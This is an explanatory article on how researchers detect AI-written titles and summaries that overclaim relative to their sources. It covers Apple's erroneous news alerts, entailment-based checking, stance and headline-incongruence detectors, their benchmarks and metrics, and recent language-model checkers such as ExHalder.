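# Detecting AI-written titles and summaries that claim more than their source supports

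## What does it mean for a title or summary to claim more than its source supports?

Many readers see only the headline, alert, abstract or summary of a longer text, and language models now write many of these. These short texts sometimes contain *overclaims*, which are claims that are broader, stronger, more certain or more detailed than the source text supports. The *source text* is whatever the title or summary describes, such as an article, a scientific paper, a record of events or a set of results. Researchers have built several kinds of program to detect overclaims, and some have used the programs' scores to train the models that write summaries.

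### Apple's news alerts

A well-known series of overclaims followed the UK launch of Apple Intelligence, Apple's package of AI features, in December 2024. One feature condenses the alerts an iPhone user has missed into a single message. That month, some users saw a message under the name of BBC News that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom police had arrested after the murder of the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The BBC News article *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* also described a message of 21 November that condensed three New York Times alerts. Part of it read "Netanyahu arrested", but the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

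Two more false alerts reached BBC readers on 3 January 2025. One said the darts player Luke Littler had "won PDC World Championship", when he had only won a semi-final the night before and the final was still hours away. The other read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". According to BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, it appeared to come from a story about the Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

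Apple did not respond to the BBC's December complaint until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this was not enough, and the errors continued. *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) lists several under the Washington Post's name, including a claim that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had lost his job. In mid-January Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps, which *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (BBC News) treated as a rare reversal for the company.

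The suspension lasted about half a year in test software and a little longer for the public. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported in July that the summaries were back. Users now choose whether to receive news summaries, which appear in italics with a notice that Apple Intelligence wrote them. The settings screen shows a red warning, quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." According to Pearl, the warning was still there as of August 2026, and Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still describes how to turn on notification summaries.

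It is hard to tell whether the summaries have become more accurate. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports about one wrong summary a week across all apps in the past and none recalled since the feature returned, but this is one person's experience, and Apple had disclosed little about what it changed. The deals Apple announced with the BBC and other publishers in November 2026 concern a separate product, the assistant Siri AI, and iMore's *Siri AI’s news partnerships include AP and BBC* (2026) points out that Apple gave no comparative accuracy figures for that either.

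### Faithfulness and truth

These alerts were false, but for an automatic detector, the more useful objection is that nothing in the BBC's reporting supported them. A claim is *supported* if a careful reader could conclude it from the source text alone. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a text's source supports its claims, whether or not the claims are true.

A lucky guess is unfaithful to its source even if it turns out to be true, as the Littler alert shows. The alert's claim that Littler had won the final was false during the day and became true when he won that Friday evening. It was still unfaithful to the BBC's story, which reported on a semi-final, because nobody could have learned from that story who had won the final.

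Different words in the Nadal alert count as errors under the two standards. Pearl counts "Brazilian" as a second mistake, since Nadal is Spanish. But the story that the alert apparently came from supported "Brazilian" and didn't support the name.

Faithful summaries can also be false. If a reporter gets a date wrong, a faithful summary repeats the wrong date, and comparing the summary with its source will not reveal the error. But a program can attempt to apply the narrower standard using only the two texts, without any knowledge of the world.

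Checking a summary against its source requires first deciding which text is the source. Apple's feature summarized alerts, which were themselves summaries of articles, so a detail could be missing from the alert but present in the article. Claims also need to be judged separately. The message about Mangione had three items, and the two about Syria and South Korea were accurate, so a single score for the whole message would hide the harmful claim about Mangione.

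### Six ways for a title to go wrong

Real alerts tend to have several faults at once, so an invented study makes the kinds easier to separate. Suppose the source text is this:

> For four weeks, 120 office workers kept a diary. Those who walked at lunch reported 11 minutes more sleep a night than those who did not. The researchers could not rule out other causes.

The first title below is supported. Each of the others goes wrong in its own way.

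| Kind | Title | Words that carry the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Office workers who walked at lunch reported 11 minutes more sleep, but the cause is unclear | None |
| Contradiction | Office workers who walked at lunch reported less sleep | "less" |
| Added detail | Office workers who took a brisk walk in the park at lunch reported more sleep | "brisk", "in the park" |
| Wider scope | People who walk at lunch report more sleep | "People", and the present tense of "walk" and "report" |
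| Stronger certainty | Diary study confirms that office workers who walked at lunch slept longer | "confirms", and "slept" where the source has "reported" |
| Correlation turned into cause | Lunchtime walks added 11 minutes to office workers' reported sleep | "added" |
| Misleading omission | Office workers who walked at lunch reported more sleep | None; the fault lies in leaving out "11 minutes" and the caveat |

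Added detail is often plausible and therefore easy to miss. The research group AI Forensics tested Apple's on-device model on deliberately ambiguous texts. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that the model's summaries invented an association in 15% of 900 ambiguous social scenarios, and that 72% of these inventions followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, a model about a third of the size, invented associations in 6%. In a larger set of 70,000 scenarios, where a pronoun could refer to a person in one profession or another, 77% of the summaries picked one although the source had not. The group designed these texts to induce guessing, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary news alerts go wrong. They do show that a summariser may resolve an ambiguity without any sign to the reader.

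Wider scope, or *overgeneralisation*, extends a finding to more people, methods, settings or times than the source covers. It is common enough in AI summaries of science that researchers have measured its rate. Small changes in wording can cause it. If a summary changes "office workers who walked" to "people who walk", the new noun extends the finding from particular office workers to people in general, and the present tense extends it from a particular month to any time.

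The title about certainty overstates the study in two ways. "Confirms" presents a single diary study as a settled result. "Slept" is less noticeable but probably worse, because the researchers had only what the workers wrote down, and people misjudge their own sleep. The causal title keeps "reported" but claims that the walks improved sleep, which the study doesn't show. Workers with lighter workloads might have had time to walk at lunch and also slept better, even if the walks had no effect.

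These faults can also occur together. A newspaper would more likely print "Lunchtime walks help you sleep", where "help" implies causation and "you" extends the claim to every reader. The headline also leaves out the diary.

Omission is harder to judge. Every word of the last title is supported, but a reader will probably assume a worthwhile gain and a causal link, which it doesn't state. All summaries leave things out, so no rule can forbid omission altogether, but some omissions remove the point of the source. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno asked two consumer AI systems for neutral, factual summaries of two nearly identical animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. A program that compared each sentence of those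 19 with the clip might have found nothing false.

Some misleading omissions can't be detected by checking a single summary against its source, however carefully. AI Forensics had Apple's model summarise 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of cases when the character was White, 64% when Black and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. Each mention may be faithful to its story, so the slant is visible only across the whole set.

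### Entailment

To turn "a careful reader could conclude it" into something that a program can predict, researchers borrow the idea of *entailment*. One text, the *premise*, entails another, the *hypothesis*, when a reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. The standard is everyday reading, which is looser than logical proof. *Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of predicting how two texts stand to each other, usually with three labels:

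- Entailed: a reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true.
- Contradicted: a reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is false.
- Neutral: the premise does not settle the matter.

Related detectors classify an article's *stance* towards a headline's claim as agree, disagree, discuss or unrelated.

If the diary study is the premise and each of the six faulty titles is a hypothesis, the title with "reported less sleep" is contradicted. Four titles are neutral. The one about a brisk walk in the park is neutral because the workers may have walked elsewhere, and the one about people in general is neutral because the study covered only 120 office workers. The titles with "confirms" and "added" are neutral because the study doesn't establish whether the walkers actually slept longer or whether the walks were the reason. The title with the omission is entailed,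 so it passes despite being faulty.

Most overclaims count as neutral because they usually start from something in the source and go further than the evidence supports, whereas a contradiction has to conflict with the source. A detector that looked only for contradictions would catch one of the six titles, while one that treated both contradicted and neutral claims as unsupported would catch five. A program for checking summaries should therefore generally reduce the three labels to two, entailed and not entailed.

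However, the neutral label groups overclaims with unrelated statements. "The office canteen closes at two" is neutral towards the diary study, just as a causal overclaim is, because the source settles neither. Small changes in phrasing can also change the label. "Lunchtime walks lengthen sleep" is neutral, but "The researchers showed that lunchtime walks lengthen sleep" is contradicted, because the researchers could not rule out other causes. "Some people who walked at lunch reported more sleep" is entailed, although "people" was the offending word in the table.

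Human labellers will not always agree either. Someone who reads that a court has issued a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest would probably conclude that he is still free, and so label the alert "Netanyahu arrested" as contradicted. A stricter labeller could decide that a warrant leaves the question open and choose neutral. Both would call the alert unsupported, so their disagreement would matter a good deal with three labels but not at all with two.

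### Scores and rewards

A *checker* is a model that takes a source text and a claim and returns a score or verdict on whether the source supports the claim. Researchers grade checkers and other detectors against human labels, using several measures. For example, if 20 of 100 titles overclaim, a detector might flag 25 titles and be right about 15 of them. The other ten are *false alarms*, which are supported titles flagged as unsupported.

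- Precision is the share of flagged titles that really contain overclaims, here 15 of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of overclaims that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low, and here comes to 0.67.
- Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one; the detector's F1 on supported titles is 0.90, and the average is 0.78.
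- Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of overclaims and of supported titles that the detector gets right, here 75% and 87.5%, or about 81%.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can make a poor detector look good. A detector that never flagged anything would judge 80 of the 100 titles correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss.

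Precision depends heavily on how common overclaims are, which matters for anything like phone alerts. Suppose only one title in a hundred contains an overclaim and the detector is as good as before. Among 10,000 titles, it would catch 75 of the 100 overclaims and raise about 1,240 false alarms. Precision would drop from 60% to about 6%, while recall and balanced accuracy would stay the same. A detector can therefore get a decent benchmark score and still raise too many false alarms for an editor to keep using it.

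A checker's score can also serve as a *training reward*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A *faithfulness reward* is higher when a checker finds the output supported. The checker's mistakes then affect training as well as evaluation. If the checker misses causal overclaims, "Lunchtime walks added 11 minutes" gets the same reward as the supported title, so training does not favor the supported one.

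## What can headline-mismatch and stance detectors tell apart?

Programs that compare a headline with an article predate the language models that now write news alerts, and they come from two lines of research. One predicts the stance an article takes towards a claim, and began with journalists who tracked rumours. The other looks for *incongruence*, where a headline's claim is unrelated to, or different from, what the article says. Detectors of both kinds score above 90% on some tests, mostly by recognising when a headline and an article are about different things. But a headline that overclaims is usually about the same thing as its article.

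### Rumours and stance

The stance data came from journalists working with the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, who collected rumours from sites such as snopes.com and from Twitter, then searched for articles that mentioned each one. They labelled an article "for" if it stated without hedging that the claim was true, "against" if it stated without hedging that the claim was false, and "observing" if it repeated the claim without assessing it. They also wrote a headline summarising each article. Ferreira and Vlachos, in *Emergent* (2016), turned these records into a dataset of 300 claims and 2,595 articles. About 48% of the articles were for their claim, 37% observing and 15% against.

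One of the rumours was that the singer Robert Plant had ripped up an $800 million contract to reunite Led Zeppelin. An article headed "No, Robert Plant Didn't Rip Up an $800 Million Contract" was labelled against, and one in which he "reportedly" tore it up was labelled observing. An article whose headline had him turning down £500 million was labelled for, even though turning down money is not the same as ripping up a contract. Stance is about which side an article takes, and an article can take a claim's side without supporting all of its details.

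The "observing" label is the closest of the three to an overclaim. A summary of the "reportedly" article that stated as fact that Plant tore up the contract would be more certain than its source. Ferreira and Vlachos found this label the hardest to predict. Their classifier compared each claim with the journalist's headline for the article. It used the words in the headline, how close a hedging or refuting word was to the main verb in the sentence's grammatical structure, and how well the words of the two texts matched, counting paraphrases as matches. It was right 73% of the time, against 47% for an entailment system trained on the same data. It found 89% of the "for" cases but only 54% of the "observing" ones, since a headline that repeats a claim with a hedge looks a lot like one that endorses it.

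### The Fake News Challenge

In 2017 Dean Pomerleau and Delip Rao organised the first stage of the Fake News Challenge (FNC-1), which drew 50 teams. They built it from the Emergent records but made the task harder by requiring programs to compare a headline with a whole article. The labels were "agree", "disagree", "discuss" (the article covers the same topic without taking a position) and "unrelated".

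For each rumour, the organisers paired every article with every headline that the journalists had written about that rumour, and labelled the pairs. They made unrelated pairs by randomly matching headlines with articles about other rumours. A few thousand texts yielded 75,385 pairs, of which 72.8% were labelled "unrelated", 17.7% "discuss", 7.4% "agree" and 2.0% "disagree". Rumours in the test set did not appear in the training set.

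*A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of all four labels for one headline, "Hundreds of Palestinians flee floods in Gaza as Israel opens dams". The agreeing article reported the evacuation and the opening of the dams as fact. In the discussing article, Palestinian officials said Israel had opened the dams, and Israel denied it. The disagreeing article led with Israel's statement that there were no dams in the south of the country. The unrelated article was about an Apple phone that supposedly caught people's hair.

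If that headline had run above the article that only discusses the claim, it would have overstated the claim's certainty. Pairing it with the unrelated article would have been a mistake in matching headlines to articles.

Programs earned 0.25 points for correctly deciding whether a pair was related, and another 0.75 for identifying the stance of a related pair. A program's score was its share of the points available. The organisers meant this weighting to keep unrelated pairs from dominating the score, but it did not correct the imbalance among the related pairs, most of which were labelled "discuss".

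A short calculation shows how much that mattered. According to Riedel, Augenstein and colleagues (2017), in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge*, the test set had 18,349 unrelated pairs, 4,464 discuss, 1,903 agree and 697 disagree, for 11,651.25 available points. Suppose a program separates the unrelated pairs perfectly and answers "discuss" for everything else. It earns:

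- 4,587.25 points for the unrelated pairs
- 4,464 points for the discuss pairs
- 650 points for recognising that the 2,600 agree and disagree pairs are related

The total is 9,701.25, or a score of 0.833. The winning team, from the security company Talos Intelligence, scored 0.820.

Assuming perfect separation is only slightly generous, since the best systems had an F1 of about 0.99 on unrelated pairs. The program's macro-averaged F1 is only 0.444, the average of 1 on "unrelated", 0.774 on "discuss" and zero on the other two labels. Hanselowski and colleagues proposed this measure as a replacement after reproducing the top three systems. Under it, the second-placed team, Athene, would have won.

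| | Always "discuss" if related | Talos (winner) | Athene | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, unrelated | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| F1, discuss | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.765 |
| F1, agree | 0 | 0.539 | 0.487 | 0.588 |
| F1, disagree | 0 | 0.035 | 0.151 | 0.667 |
| Macro F1 | 0.444 | 0.582 | 0.604 | 0.754 |
| Official score | 0.833 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.859 |

The systems were already about as good as people on "unrelated" and "discuss", and not far behind on "agree". Nearly all of the remaining gap between systems and people was on "disagree", where the winning system's F1 was 0.035.

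The third-placed system, by Riedel and colleagues, was a small neural network. Its inputs were counts of common words in the headline and the article, plus one number for how similar the two texts' vocabularies were. It correctly labelled 46 of the 697 pairs in which the article disagreed with the headline. It labelled 356 of the others "discuss" and 116 "unrelated". It labelled the remaining 179, about a quarter of all the disagreeing pairs, "agree".

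People didn't find the stance labels easy either. Hanselowski and colleagues asked five people to label 200 pairs and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.686 over all the pairs but 0.218 on the related pairs alone. Individual carelessness may explain part of this, because when the researchers combined the five people's answers into one label per pair, agreement with the journalists' original labels was higher, at 0.552 on the related pairs. Still, much of the overall agreement came from the unrelated pairs, which were easy to label.

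### What the stance systems had learned

The error analysis by Hanselowski and colleagues suggests that the top three systems worked mostly by matching words. If an unrelated headline and article shared vocabulary, the systems tended to treat them as related. For example, a headline about a doctor who took a selfie during surgery on Joan Rivers was labeled as agreeing with an article about a teenager who woke up during brain surgery. If a related headline and article used synonyms instead of the same words, the systems often labeled them unrelated.

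Words such as "reports", "said" and "allegedly" pushed the verdict to "discuss". This rule is sensible because articles that only repeat a rumour do use such words, but nearly every news story contains "said", including those that confirm or debunk a claim. Disagreement had few cues beyond "false", "hoax" and "fake", and writers often deny things without using those words. One article said that if the Rivers story "sounded outlandish, that's because it was", and the verdict was "agree".

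Such cues transfer poorly to other data. The researchers also made 17,792 pairs from readers' posts in New York Times online debates and kept a fifth of them for testing. On that test set, the winner's macro F1 was 0.573 after training on the debates. After training on FNC-1, it was 0.365, and the F1 on "disagree" was zero.

Borges, Martins and Calado (2018), in *Combining Similarity Features and Deep Representation Learning for Stance Detection*, trained parts of a neural network on large collections of entailment examples before training it on FNC-1. They also gave it hand-made measures of how similar the two texts were. The network did only slightly better than the best earlier system, and the hand-made measures still helped a great deal. Borges et al. also point out that the organisers' baseline, which mostly counted shared words and phrases, had beaten several widely used deep networks.

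An editor could use a stance detector as a rough overclaim detector by treating every answer except "agree" as a warning. Judging by the third-placed system's results on related headline-article pairs, this would have flagged 86% of the pairs in which the article did not back the headline, but also 56% of those in which it did, which is far too many false alarms.

### Headlines that misrepresent their own articles

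FNC-1 was a step towards fact-checking, meant to find out what many outlets were saying about one claim. Detecting whether a headline misrepresents its article is a different problem, and *Incongruent Headlines* (Chesney, Liakata and colleagues, 2017) argued that it needed its own methods and data.

Their main example is a headline from the Express, "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer". The article quoted a scientist calling it "a leading environmental cause of cancer deaths". The headline omits "environmental", which puts air pollution ahead of smoking. It also omits "a", as headline writers routinely do to save space, which turns one of several leading causes into the leading cause. The article also quoted another source who said that other things, particularly smoking, had a much bigger effect.

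Another set of examples comes from Volvo's 2017 announcement that every car it launched from 2019 would have an electric motor, though many would still burn petrol or diesel as well. A Swedish business newspaper wrote that Volvo would stop developing cars with combustion engines, and Reuters reported that Volvo would go "all electric with new models from 2019". The overclaim was already in the title of Volvo's own press release, "Volvo Cars to go all electric".

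None of these headlines looks suspicious by itself, unlike clickbait, which uses teasing language, the word "you", numbers and celebrities. A classifier that used 14 such features detected clickbait with 93% accuracy. The Express headline has none of these features and states its misleading conclusion plainly, so a detector can only catch it by comparing it with the article.

Chesney and colleagues examined part of the FNC-1 data and concluded that its labels did not fit the problem of exaggerated headlines. The "unrelated" pairs were made by random shuffling, and most headlines in the data were not the ones their articles had run under. The "disagree" label was too strong, because an exaggerated headline need not contradict its article. Chesney and colleagues suggested other approaches, such as extracting the article's key claims first, testing for entailment, or generating a good headline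 automatically and measuring how far the real one departs from it. *MuSeM* (2020) used the last approach, comparing each headline with a synthetic one, and reported significantly better results than earlier methods on two public datasets.

### Synthetic mismatches

Most later work kept the word "incongruent" but trained on examples quite different from the Express headline. Neural networks of the time needed very large training sets, and paying people to mark exaggerated headlines in a million articles was too expensive. In *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2018) created examples artificially. They collected over four million articles, nearly everything published in South Korea between January 2016 and October 2017. To make an incongruent example, they kept an article's headline and inserted paragraphs from another article into its body,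 up to just under half of the resulting text. Unaltered articles served as congruent examples. The training set had 1.7 million articles, half of each kind.

Their most accurate model, the Attentive Hierarchical Dual Encoder, worked in stages, because a news article of 500 words was too long for the recurrent networks of the day to process in one go:

1. One network goes through each paragraph word by word and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content.
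2. Another network goes through the sequence of paragraph vectors and adjusts each one in the light of its neighbours. The headline goes through the same two steps.
3. The model compares each paragraph *i* with the headline to get a relevance score *s*ᵢ, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1: *a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ).
4. The weighted sum of the paragraph vectors, *b*, stands for the article. With *h* for the headline, the model's incongruence score is σ(*h*ᵀ*Mb* + *c*), where *M* and *c* are learned and σ squeezes the result into a probability.

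This model classified 90.4% of the synthetic test articles correctly, compared with 67.7% for decision trees using the kind of hand-made features that Talos used in FNC-1.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, which scores the headline against each paragraph separately and uses the highest incongruence score for the whole article. It improved most of the models. The method suits articles with implanted paragraphs, since one foreign paragraph is enough to show that the article was altered. For overclaims, the rule is nearly the opposite of what is needed, because a headline is supported if any part of the article supports it, whatever the other paragraphs are about. An article with an exaggerated headline may also contain no foreign paragraph at all.

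Synthetic data can also contain accidental clues. Lee, Jang and Kim (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Approach for Detecting Low-Quality Documents* that implanting makes the incongruent articles longer than the congruent ones, so a model may learn to measure length. Later datasets avoided this by swapping text between articles. One of them exchanged the entire bodies of two articles from the same narrow news category. On that dataset, a classifier that used only word frequencies from the combined text scored 50.1%, about chance, because a swapped body is a normal article. Models that compared headline and body reached 92.0% and 93.7%, so they learn to compare the two texts and can tell apart two stories from the same news category.

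The 92.0% is the result for Lee, Jang and Kim's graph model. Its nodes are the title, subheading, body text, picture caption and combinations of them, and linked nodes exchange information. After four rounds of exchange, a classifier judges the whole. Other graph models give each paragraph its own node. In *Incongruity Detection between Bangla News Headline and Body Content*, Palash, Khan and colleagues (2022) linked paragraph nodes to a headline node and trained the model to put heavier weights on the links of paragraphs that belonged to the article. An implanted paragraph then contributes little to the headline's node, and the resulting contrast helps the final classifier.

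### Real articles

The best evidence on ordinary news comes from the Korean team. Yoon and colleagues collected 232,261 articles from early 2018 and read a random sample, but it contained too few incongruent headlines for a test. They then read only the articles their model scored highest. All of the top 25 had incongruent headlines, as did 82% of the top 250.

This is a success, and a detector that finds about 200 bad headlines in four months of news could be useful. However, 250 articles is only about one in 930 of the collection, and nobody knows how many of the rest had incongruent headlines. The test measures precision at the very top of the ranking, but not recall. It also doesn't show whether headlines like the Express one scored high or low.

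Palash and colleagues got worse results. Their Bangla model was over 90% accurate on synthetic articles from several newspapers, but when they checked its output on real, unaltered articles by hand, they reported "very poor performance" and gave no figure. They attributed this to training the model only on synthetic mismatches and to splitting the articles into paragraphs arbitrarily, which they had to do because the text had no paragraph breaks. They also found that the model flagged some honest articles, such as news briefings. A briefing collects several unrelated items under one headline, so a model that detects out-of-place paragraphs can mistake it for a doctored article. The model was 73% accurate at sorting a little over 200 readers' comments into relevant and irrelevant.

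The two results are not directly comparable. The Korean team checked only the model's most confident predictions, where any detector looks most accurate, and had far more training data with genuine paragraphs. But both teams' models were at least 90% accurate on synthetic data, and that accuracy evidently did not predict how they would do on real articles.

In *BaitWatcher*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2020) put the Korean model into a browser extension that shows an incongruence score when a reader hovers over a headline. Fourteen people in their twenties tried it for half an hour each. Ten said that the scores affected which articles they chose. For three of those ten, the scores partly had the opposite of the intended effect, because a high score made them curious and they clicked to find out what was wrong with the headline. One person saw no alarming scores, which is consistent with how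 rare incongruent headlines are.

Readers may also disagree about what counts as incongruent. Yoon and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers about high-scoring articles from two outlets with poor reputations, one conservative and one liberal. Non-liberal workers judged the two outlets' headlines about equally incongruent, while liberals were more lenient towards the liberal outlet. Labels from a politically lopsided group of annotators could therefore bias a detector.

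### Topic mismatch and overclaims

Negative examples determine what a detector learns. In FNC-1, almost three quarters of the pairs combined a headline with an article on a different subject. In the synthetic corpora, every negative example contains text from another story. Both kinds of data train a model to detect a change of subject. A title that overclaims hardly ever changes the subject, because whoever wrote it, human or machine, started from the article and claimed slightly more than it supports.

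The six faulty titles for the diary study of 120 office workers who walked at lunch are all about walking at lunch and sleep, as is every sentence of the study. A detector trained on implanted paragraphs would therefore find nothing foreign in any of them. A stance detector that matched a careful human labeller would label the title with "less sleep" as "disagree". It would probably label the rest "agree", including the one that turned a correlation into a cause, because the study's finding is in the same direction as those titles. A strict labeller might choose "discuss" for the title with "confirms". So even a perfect stance detector would catch only one or two of the six. It would most surely catch the "disagree" title, but the winner of FNC-1 had an F1 of 0.035 on that label.

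Park and colleagues rejected the stance datasets for their purpose because a related headline can also be incongruent. Their example is an article headed "You Wouldn't Believe What Happens If You Do Yoga", which turns out to be an advertisement for a yoga course. "Related" would be the correct label, since both headline and article are about yoga. But the implanted paragraphs they used to train their own model are not much like the yoga article either. They chose paragraphs on similar topics, which makes the task harder, but these paragraphs still came from different stories. Lee, Jang and Kim examined their model's mistakes and found that it had particular trouble with articles that subtly swapped in different content about the same issue. They thought it would need a better grasp of numbers, dates, sequences and specialist knowledge, which are the things a title usually gets wrong when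 it overclaims.

These detectors are still useful for gross errors. They were trained on faults like an alert attached to the wrong story or a summary that includes material from a neighbouring article, and they need little compute. They would probably have missed the error in Apple's "Netanyahu arrested" summary, because the alerts it summarised were about Netanyahu and an arrest warrant.

### Language models on the same tasks

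Modern language models depend less on matching words, but their published results on stance are modest. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 2,000 Korean news articles on 47 public issues, each labelled by two trained annotators as supportive, neutral or oppositional towards its issue. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the language models prompted directly, was right on 66.1% of the test articles. Adding a smaller trained model's predicted stance labels for the headline, opening paragraph, conclusion and quotations raised this to 67.8%. With human labels for those parts, a fine-tuned model reached 83.7%, which means much of the difficulty lay in judging the stance of the parts.

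The typical error was failing to recognize support. Of 323 supportive articles, Gemini labelled 128 neutral and 48 oppositional. News articles often show their position through whom they quote and what they put first, without stating it. The models in this study were small even for 2025, and today's would very likely do better. The task also differs from FNC-1's because the stance target is a political issue, not a headline.

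Scores are much higher when the texts take clear sides. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a classifier that labels documents retrieved in answer to a question as pro, con or neutral. It was fine-tuned from a model already trained on entailment. Its macro F1 was 0.889 on 588 documents about topics it had not seen in training, and its F1 on con documents was 0.848. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025), a survey, lists macro F1 scores of 79 for the language model Mistral on one stance dataset and about 86 for an older type of model on posts about COVID-19. Better stance detection still wouldn't catch most overclaims, because it identifies which side a text is on, and an overclaiming title is normally on the same side as its source.

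A user can also skip the old labels and ask a language model whether a headline is misleading. *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models* (2024) did this with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini, giving each model the headline and the article's content and asking for an explanation. This question is much closer to the one that matters, but the test had only 60 articles. Human annotators considered 37 of the headlines misleading, so a model that always answered "misleading" would have been right 62% of the time, though in a random sample of real news it would nearly always be wrong.

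Some recent work targets faults that neither stance nor topic can capture. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) deals with news previews, each a headline plus an image, that mislead by leaving something out. Its method uses a model to estimate what a reader would understand from the preview, compares that with what the full context would convey, and rewrites the headline if the two differ. Human annotators still disagreed about some previews, mainly because they drew different implications from the same headline and image. They also disagreed about how much information a rewritten headline needed to add. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable, because an omission misleads only through what a reader infers.

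When a model is asked directly whether a headline is misleading, its answer depends on the headline's tone. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, gave four Chinese language models differently framed headlines for the same events. Changing the frame alone shifted the models' judgments of how misleading a headline was and how severe the event was. Emotionally intensified headlines raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive reframing lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Supplying the article's text reduced the bias in severity by 54% to 80%, depending on the model. That is a strong reason never to judge a headline without its article, though some bias remained in every model.

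## Do headline methods work on headlines written by machines?

No one appears to have published a test of a stance or incongruence detector on AI-written titles that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. The nearest evidence comes from research on slightly different questions. Google trained detectors on machine-written headlines, and its best English detector missed about a third of the bad headlines. Researchers in Italy scored machine-written headlines with a classifier that predicts whether a headline belongs to its article, and journalists who read a sample found some dishonest headlines.

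### Stance and support

Someone auditing a headline wants to know whether the article supports it as worded. A stance detector predicts which side the article takes, which may not show whether it supports that wording. *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024), from Google, sorts the faults of machine-written headlines into seven types and gives an example of each. The last column below shows the stance label each article would probably get under the rules of FNC-1, the 2017 stance competition.

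| Fault | Machine-written headline | What the article reported | Likely stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Meghan McCain criticizes vaccine | Her comments about the vaccine rollout drew a backlash | Discuss |
| Missing information | Comcast to increase internet fees | Comcast would charge heavy users in the Northeast more | Agree |
| Off topic | Meghan Markle holds Archie in South Africa | She visited a girls' club on her tour of Africa | Unrelated |
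| Other, neutral | School closings in danville | A school in Jackson County, Florida, closed for the year | Unrelated |
| Opinion as fact | Apple to launch with iPad Air | Rumours predicted a new iPad Air | Discuss |
| Wrong number | Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos sells $1.9 billion in shares | He sold $3.1 billion | Agree |
| Other, contradictory | Auburn loss to Tulane | Auburn beat Tulane 24–6 | Disagree |

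All seven headlines are bad, and they fall under all four labels. The Comcast article agrees that some fees will rise, but the company said the vast majority of its customers would not be affected. The Bezos article agrees that he sold shares, and a different sum does not change the label, as in the Robert Plant case.

"Discuss" is just as hard to use. Suppose the Apple article had run under the headline "Will Apple launch a new iPad Air?" The article takes no position on that, so the label would be "discuss", and the headline would be fair. "Apple to launch new iPad Air" would get the same label even though it presents a rumour as a plan. An auditor who passed every "agree" and flagged every "discuss" would miss the Comcast headline and flag the fair question.

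### ExHalder

In an earlier Google project, *Why is this misleading?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023) built ExHalder, a program that decides whether an article supports a headline. They call an unsupported headline "hallucinated". In their opening example, a model wrote "Cambridge university to stop online lectures" for an article titled "Cambridge University moves all lectures online until summer 2021". The headline reverses the news, although four of its six words also appear in the title. ExHalder rejected it, and its stated reason was that stopping online lectures conflicts with moving all lectures online.

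The researchers collected 6,270 pairs of articles and headlines. The headlines came from NHNet, a Google system designed to write one headline for a group of stories about the same event. Three people with journalism degrees judged each pair, and the majority verdict became the label. By this measure, 1,934 headlines were hallucinated and 4,336 were supported. For 2,074 pairs, the raters also wrote comments, which served as explanations in training.

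ExHalder has three parts, each based on T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters that turns one text into another:

- The reasoning classifier takes a headline and an article and produces a verdict with a reason, in the form "Contradict because ...".
- The hinted classifier takes a headline, an article and a reason, and produces only a verdict.
- The explainer takes a headline, an article and the correct verdict, and produces a reason.

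Because 6,270 pairs are few for a model of this size, most of the training used other data. All three parts first trained on two public collections of entailment examples in which people had explained the labels, with the premise replacing the article and the hypothesis replacing the headline. The explainer then generated extra reasons for each example, since people can word the same reason in many ways, and the two classifiers trained on the enlarged collection. Three or four extra reasons per example worked best. The parts then trained on real headlines.

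ExHalder judges a new headline with two classifiers. The reasoning classifier gives a verdict and a reason. The hinted classifier takes that reason as an additional input and gives its own verdict. The final score is the average of the two classifiers' probabilities.

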